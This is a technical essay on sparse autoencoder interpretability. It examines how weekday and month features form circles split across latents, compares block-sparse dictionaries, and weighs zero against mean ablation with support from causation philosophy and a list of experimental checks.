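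When a block's directions are perpendicular, the Euclidean norm of its coefficients doesn't depend on the angle, so every point on a ring of radius 1 has a penalty of exactly 1. An ordinary L1 dictionary only approaches that penalty as it adds more tiles, so using blocks removes the incentive to divide the circle. Rotating the axes within a block doesn't change its contribution, so zeroing one of its coefficients is as arbitrary as zeroing one latent in a captured group. Zeroing the whole block gives the same result whatever the axes.

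On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, a single block explained 93% to 97% of the variance of a shape's contribution, close to the 99% ceiling. A TopK dictionary explained about 53%. Fel and colleagues then studied InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier work had found separate neurons and SAE latents for curves at different orientations. One block stayed active for all orientations from 0° to 360° and reconstructed the whole loop.

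That loop is far from flat. The block had 16 dimensions available, and the loop's main plane, in which it goes around once, accounts for only 59% of its variance. The planes in which it goes around two and three times account for 18% and 12%, so the second circle's radius is about 0.55 of the first's. For weekdays, bends of that size out of the main plane would be enough to identify Tuesday even after an edit had moved its position in the main plane close to Monday. Editing only the main plane of a loop like this one would leave 41% of the variance untouched, so clearing a circle may require clearing other dimensions too.

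Dalili and Mahdavi apply the same idea to language models in their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder. They add a penalty on unnecessary dimensions in each group. They prove that the best solution for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere puts the whole feature in one group. The proof doesn't cover activations that combine several features.

Months in Mistral 7B are still split across eight groups, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary dictionary. Two of the eight groups account for 67% of the activity, and within the dominant one, the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

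Dalili and Mahdavi also tested in GPT-2 whether the units that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, indicate which member is present. Limited to six decoder directions per family, their dictionary identified the member 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary design. However, its reconstructions were less accurate. On a scale where zeroing the activation scores 0% and leaving it intact scores 100%, they preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the ordinary designs. This shortfall is at least three times as large, and an edit that feeds the model the reconstruction would include it.

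A group can also contain more than one circle. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of the same six dimensions. Zeroing it throughout "On Monday, March 3, 1997" would affect the month and the year as well as the day, so any change in the output could come from all three.

Bilinear autoencoders compute each latent from products of pairs of activation entries, so one latent can equal $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the squared distance from the centre of a ring. That distance is the same for all seven days, so the latent can detect a weekday without being a tile. In the plane, the latent equals zero only at the centre, so zeroing it would remove the day and leave $w$ in place, unless the latent also included the axis of the cone.

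### Whether removing a block removes the concept

No one has yet shown that zeroing a block removes a concept from a language model. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun generate images while moving within a block. Moving through the block for pretzels, for example, changes the twists in the pretzels the model generates. This shows that position within the block affects the image, but it doesn't test what happens when the block is zeroed.

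The best evidence on removal is still Dalili and Mahdavi's Mistral experiment, in which removing the weekday block roughly halved the probability of weekday names. They cleared the block's eight dimensions rather than zeroing its coefficients. Zeroing would probably have removed less, because it would have left behind anything the encoder had missed.

Eight dimensions should be enough in principle, because the averages for the seven days span at most seven, even counting the shared part and all the bends. If the information that survived was still in the same activation, the block must have missed some of those dimensions. The second-best block could be a backup, even though removing it alone had little effect. Dalili and Mahdavi don't report removing both at once.

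Adding the concept worked better than removing it. For the addition, the weekday in the prompt was replaced with an unrelated noun, as in "The class meets on lamp. The class meets on". The vector added at the noun was the weekday block's average contribution at weekday names.

| Amount added | Probability of a weekday name | Probability of a month name, using the month block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.6% |
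| The average contribution | 52.0% | 34.6% |
| Twice the average | 80.1% | 78.7% |

If that average covers the seven days evenly, their positions on the ring cancel and only the shared part $w$ remains. The experiment would then show that $w$ alone can make the model expect a weekday, without any information about which one. The effect appeared even in prompts that called for a month, such as "The contract ends in lamp. The contract ends in", where twice the weekday vector raised the probability of a weekday name from 0.1% to 43.4%.

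The block can produce the concept when its vector is added at twice its natural strength. Removing the block tests whether the model needs it, and this has about half the effect expected if the model fully depended on the block. Only removal is relevant to a researcher who wants to know what a model would do without the concept.

### When the day isn't on the circle

Even a perfect edit of the circle at one token and layer can leave the concept intact elsewhere, and possibly in another form. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary addition that *Arithmetic in the Wild* found at layer 18 takes the day off the circle partway through a calculation. At the last token of a question such as "what day is three days after Friday?", the order of events is roughly this:

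| Stage | What the last token holds |
|---|---|
| Just before the layer 18 MLP | the starting day and the duration, separately |
| Just after it | their sum, as an ordinary number |
| From layers 22 to 25 | the answer, on the weekday circle |

To locate the information at the last token, the researchers trained small subspaces so that copying their contents from one prompt to another would predictably change the answer. Swapping the starting day or month worked more than 95% of the time just before the layer 18 MLP. The success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points just after the MLP, because the model had already combined the month with the duration.

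Copying the result between tasks shows that it is a number. The researchers took the model's state after "six months after August" and put it into a plain addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and the edit never made a month name more likely. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The information that distinguishes them therefore can't lie on the month circle. The researchers report similar results for weekdays.

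Clearing the weekday circle at the last token just after layer 18 would therefore remove little. The model would still have the sum and could convert it to a day a few layers later. Clearing the circle at the day's own token after the model has copied the day elsewhere would be equally ineffective. Edits at layer 28, such as the steering by Wurgaft and colleagues, come after the answer has returned to the circle, which helps explain why they work so well at the last token.

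The number stage also produces errors that look like damage to the circle. Two neurons in the layer 18 MLP track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers set just those two to zero, probability shifted from the correct month to its neighbours. A coarse dictionary can cause the same kind of error by moving Tuesday's activation next to Monday's. We therefore can't tell from a neighbouring answer whether an edit damaged the position on the circle or the arithmetic that follows.

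These results come from only one model and only questions that involve adding. When a sentence just mentions a day, the model has no sum to compute, and the circle may matter for longer. But a test of removal has to match the route the information takes in the task. For calendar questions in Llama, that means editing the day's token before the model copies the day to another token, or editing both tokens, and then checking that the answer no longer depends on which day the prompt names.

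## Whether zero can still be the default for a single latent

The case for zero started from how seldom a sparse latent is active. A latent for Tuesday may be off on more than 99% of tokens, which makes zero its usual value. But experimenters zero a latent where it is on, and on the token "Tuesday" this one is almost never off. The objection to zero goes like this:

1. An ablation compares the model's output with the output under a replacement value. Calling that value the default means that it represents the normal or absent condition.
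2. Whether a value is normal depends on the rest of the activation, and not only on how common the value is overall.
3. Where a tile is active, zero is a rare value for it, given the rest of the activation.
4. Zeroing a tile therefore doesn't show what the model does when the concept is absent or in its normal state.

The conclusion follows if the three premises hold. The claim that zero is rare is the easiest to check, because anyone with the dictionary could count how often zero occurs.

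### Off on most tokens, on for "Tuesday"

Take a dictionary with a general weekday latent and one latent for each day. The following counts for a million tokens are an illustration, not measurements:

| General weekday latent | Another day's latent | Tuesday latent off | Tuesday latent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 998,590 | 10 |
| on | off | 4 | 196 |
| on | on | 1,198 | 2 |

The Tuesday latent is off on 99.98% of all tokens. But among the 200 tokens where the general latent is on and no other day's latent is, the Tuesday latent is off on only 4 (2%). So $P(z_i = 0)$ is close to 1, while $P(z_i = 0 \mid \text{the other latents})$ can be close to 0. Zeroing the Tuesday latent on "Tuesday" moves the activation from a pattern with 196 examples to one with 4. Those four might be words such as "weekday", which name no particular day.

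The result changes if the dictionary has no general latent and each day's latent includes its own copy of the shared part $w$. The first two rows of the table then merge. When the other days' latents are off, the Tuesday latent is off on 998,594 of 998,800 tokens (again 99.98%). Zero is now the usual value even given the other weekday latents, and zeroing the Tuesday latent gives the same pattern as "banana". The objection then depends on latents outside the weekday group, such as those for the word's spelling or for appointments. Given all of these, the Tuesday latent may still be on nearly every time.

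The premise is much stronger for tiles that share a day. Zeroing one of them leaves a combination of activations that no day has, as with Tuesday in the four-latent dictionary. The same happens if a few latents capture the whole cone and are on for every day.

### How much of the activation to hold fixed

It is reasonable to let a latent's normal value depend on the rest of the activation, but conditioning on every other latent can leave only one possible value. On a flat ring of radius 1, if the 0° latent is at 0.623 and the 180° and 270° latents are off, the 90° latent must be at 0.782, which is the value it already has on Tuesday. Replacing it with its normal value given the others would change nothing, and every latent on the ring would appear to have no effect.

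A more useful version holds the sentence fixed and varies everything that encodes the day. The normal alternatives are then other words in the same slot, and swapping one in changes all the tiles together, so the edit covers the whole circle. The objection therefore applies to any change to one tile while its neighbours keep their values, not just to setting it to zero.

Mean and resample ablation of a single tile have the same problem, because neither takes the neighbouring latents into account. The 90° latent averages 0.313 over the seven days. Setting it to that value on Tuesday leaves a point at 27° with a radius of 0.70, about halfway between Monday and Tuesday. On Friday, when the latent is off, mean ablation turns it on and moves the point 18° towards Thursday. Resampling Tuesday's value from another day gives zero four times out of six, because the latent is off on Monday, Friday,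 Saturday and Sunday. If the draw is Wednesday, the point ends up outside the ring at a radius of 1.16.

### The normal alternative to "Tuesday"

Philosophers of causation have debated a similar question: does a claim that one thing caused another need a normal state to compare with?

Most accounts treat causation as a relation between two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains that some philosophers add an alternative to the cause, an alternative to the effect, or both. Jonathan Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) defends adding both, so that one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. The alternatives don't have to be the normal ones. For example, "Tuesday" rather than "Monday" makes a model answer "Thursday" rather than "Wednesday" when asked for the day two days later. "Tuesday" rather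 than "banana" makes it answer with a day rather than something else.

On this view, zeroing one latent of a split feature is legitimate as long as the claim states the contrast, for example that a coefficient of 0.782 rather than 0 makes the model answer "Thursday" rather than "Wednesday". Shortening this to "the latent makes the model answer Thursday" is a mistake, because readers then assume that the alternative was no weekday.

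In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) do give normality a role. They define a default as an assumption about what is the case when no further information is available. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, but we drop the assumption when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, we can reasonably assume that the Tuesday latent is off for an unknown token until we learn that the token is "Tuesday".

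In Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, single variables have default or typical values, but only whole worlds are normal or abnormal. A world assigns a value to every variable in the causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by normality, and an alternative world can support a causal claim only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. As a rough guide, one world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, neither ranks above the other unless there is a special reason to rank them.

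Whether zero can be the default under these rules depends on which variables the causal model includes. If it includes only the Tuesday latent and the output, the zeroed world is more normal than the actual one, because zero is the latent's typical value. If it also includes the token, the zeroed world can't support the claim. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically stand in their usual relations to one another, and an inactive Tuesday latent on the token "Tuesday" breaks such a relation. The zeroed world is then more typical in the latent's value but less typical in the latent's relation to the token. A world with "Monday" in the sentence and Monday's value on every tile can support the claim, because it is about as normal as the actual one. So can a world with an ordinary word that isn't a weekday, if the sentence allows one.

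This ranking is partly a matter of judgement. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this in a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), but they call the causal model "the objective core of causation". A language model's output after a given edit is likewise a matter of fact, but it doesn't settle whether the edit represents a normal absence.

Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of omissions comes closest to the reasoning behind zero. Suppose a homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while a neighbour doesn't water them. Cooler weather or watering would have saved them, but some philosophers deny that the neighbour's failure to act was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock interpret this view as always ranking absences as more typical than positive events. Similarly, the argument for zero is that a latent is normally inactive. They note, though, that it can be hard to decide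 what counts as an absence. Holding one's breath, for example, could be an act or the absence of breathing. Feature absorption raises the same difficulty. If a merged Monday latent fires in place of the general weekday latent, the general latent is inactive on "Monday", but that doesn't mean that there is no weekday.

What counts as normal can also depend on norms. In an experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement was 2.2 that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 that the assistant did, even though the problem depended equally on both. Similarly, if two latents are both necessary for an output, zeroing either one will have the same effect, so the ablation can't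 show which one was behaving abnormally.

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009, summarised by Halpern and Hitchcock) found that norms of proper functioning also influence causal judgements. They argue that such judgements usually serve to identify what to correct. By those norms, a Tuesday latent should be active on the token "Tuesday". If it fires on "banana", it is malfunctioning, and zero is the right correction. If a timetable has "Tuesday" by mistake instead of "Thursday", the normal alternative is Thursday. Zero also suits the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender-related latents from a profession classifier, because the influence of those latents was a fault to correct.

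In *Cause without Default* (2017), Schaffer and Thomas Blanchard criticise the idea that causal models need defaults. One of their arguments is that it is better to adjust the model. For weekdays, this would mean replacing the tiles with a single eight-valued variable, with one value for each day and one for no weekday, so that impossible combinations of tiles could not arise. Fischer (2020), in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, defends defaults as a way to represent disagreement between people who accept the same causal model. Two researchers could agree on the output of every edit and still disagree about whether the Tuesday latent matters, because one compares Tuesday with Monday and the other compares it with no weekday.

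### What zero is still good for

Zero works as the default when one latent represents the whole concept, including the shared part. Many concepts may have such a latent, and the weekday circle is not evidence against using zero for them.

Zeroing also measures the same thing for every latent, namely how the output changes without that latent's contribution. If an experimenter ranks thousands of latents by mean ablation, the ranking depends partly on which prompts they average over. Zeroing requires no averages, so the choice of prompts affects only where the experimenter measures the effect.

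The most important defence of zeroing a single latent is that whether the model needs that latent is a separate question from whether it needs the concept. If several redundant latents represent Monday, zeroing one correctly shows that the model can do without that latent. It would be wrong to conclude that the model can do without the concept of Monday. Zeroing is also the right test if a developer plans to run the model with one latent permanently switched off, however unusual the resulting activations are.

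The preference for zero is older than sparse autoencoders. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* adopted it in 2018 for ablating single neurons and whole feature maps in image classifiers. Those units were not sparse latents, so the result is not evidence about latents that split a feature between them.

### Comparing zero with the mean

The October 2026 study by Guo and colleagues compares the two baselines for single latents. It uses the first-order effect, which is the size of the edit multiplied by the slope of the output along the decoder direction. For one token position, let $z$ be the latent's coefficient, $\Gamma$ the slope and $r$ a fixed replacement value. The average effect over prompts is

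$$\mathbb{E}[(r - z)\,\Gamma] = (r - \mathbb{E}[z])\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] - \operatorname{cov}(z, \Gamma).$$

The first term on the right is the average edit times the average slope. The covariance term reflects whether the latent tends to be strong on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. The replacement value doesn't appear in the covariance, so zero ablation and mean ablation differ only in the first term, by $r\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]$.

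In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a latent is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $z^2/4$, so the slope is $z/2$. Under zero ablation, each term of the estimate contributes −0.5, for a total of −1. Under mean ablation, $r = 1$, so the first term is zero and the total is the covariance term, −0.5. The actual changes in output are half as large, −0.5 and −0.25, because the slope changes with the coefficient.

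They estimated both terms for latents selected on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. The table gives the share of latent-task combinations in which the covariance term was the larger of the two:

| Model | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 22% |

The figures for GPT-2 and Llama are based on only 23 to 46 combinations. Even so, a good part of the effect often doesn't depend on whether the latent is set to zero or to its mean.

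For weekdays, whether that reassurance holds depends on the prompts. If every prompt contains "Tuesday", the Tuesday latent hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. The baseline then determines almost all of the effect, as it did for Caples's Python latents.

Mean ablation also edits tokens where the latent is inactive. In 213 of the 756 combinations, zeroing the latent had a non-negligible predicted effect even though the latent never fired at the final token. Zero ablation makes no edit at the final token in these cases, but mean ablation turns the latent on there. This is an advantage of zero ablation for tiles, which are inactive on most of the circle.

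A first-order effect is only a prediction of what zeroing a latent will do. When Guo and colleagues zeroed single latents, the prediction for each prompt had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where the output changed.

They also prove a result that bears on rare combinations. Suppose an edit moves activations, on average, in a direction along which they never vary across a set of prompts. A different network could then give identical outputs on all those prompts and respond to the edit in any way. A latent's correlation with the answer on such prompts can't be used to predict what zeroing it will do, because the prompts contain no information about the model's behaviour in that direction. The experimenter has to run the edit or compute the slope inside the model.

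### One latent, many effects

Setting a latent to zero in every context doesn't guarantee a consistent effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) zeroed the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and tested whether the resulting logit changes pointed in a common direction. To isolate the latent's effect, it compared the dictionary's reconstruction with the same reconstruction minus that latent.

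The main test used latents linked to the country a city is in, taken from three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,632 latents with at least eight usable contexts, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Depending on the dictionary, 14% to 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

A search had selected these latents as a group whose values could be swapped between prompts about two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, to change the country in the answer. Latents that are useful in a joint swap can therefore have quite variable effects when zeroed one at a time. Some variation is natural, since removing "France" may favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spain" in another. The search may also have picked up many latents that contribute little. The comparison doesn't establish whether a different replacement value would have given more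 consistent effects.

Neither study covers weekdays or months. For a latent that covers part of the weekday circle, the choice between zero, the mean and a resampled value is still based on the geometry and on results from other concepts.

### Checks before trusting a single zero

An experimenter can find out fairly cheaply whether zero represents absence for a particular latent. These checks assume a weekday latent, but most of them apply to any latent that might be a tile:

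1. Put all seven days and several words that aren't weekdays into the same sentences, and record the coefficients of every weekday latent. If zeroing the latent gives a pattern that the non-weekday words also produce, zero is a reasonable stand-in for absence. If no word produces the pattern, it isn't. This check needs no edits at all.
2. Give the latent the value that it has with each of the other words, and compare the results with zero. If they disagree, report the effect as a contrast with a named alternative.
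3. Swap all the weekday latents together. If the joint swap changes the answer and changing one latent doesn't, the concept matters but this latent carries only part of it. If the joint swap does nothing either, the single zero is uninformative.
4. Treat the reconstruction error the same way in both runs, either keeping it in both or leaving it out of both.
5. Zero other latents with similar firing rates and strengths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing nine latents selected for a word-classification task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine matched latents left it at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random choices. Without that comparison, some of the drop could have been the cost of removing any nine active latents.
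6. Report the results for each day and each sentence separately, since an average can hide the differences between them.
7. Repeat the test with a second dictionary for the same layer. If the two results for the "Monday" latent disagree, they probably depend on how each dictionary divides the circle, and neither number is the effect of Monday on the model.
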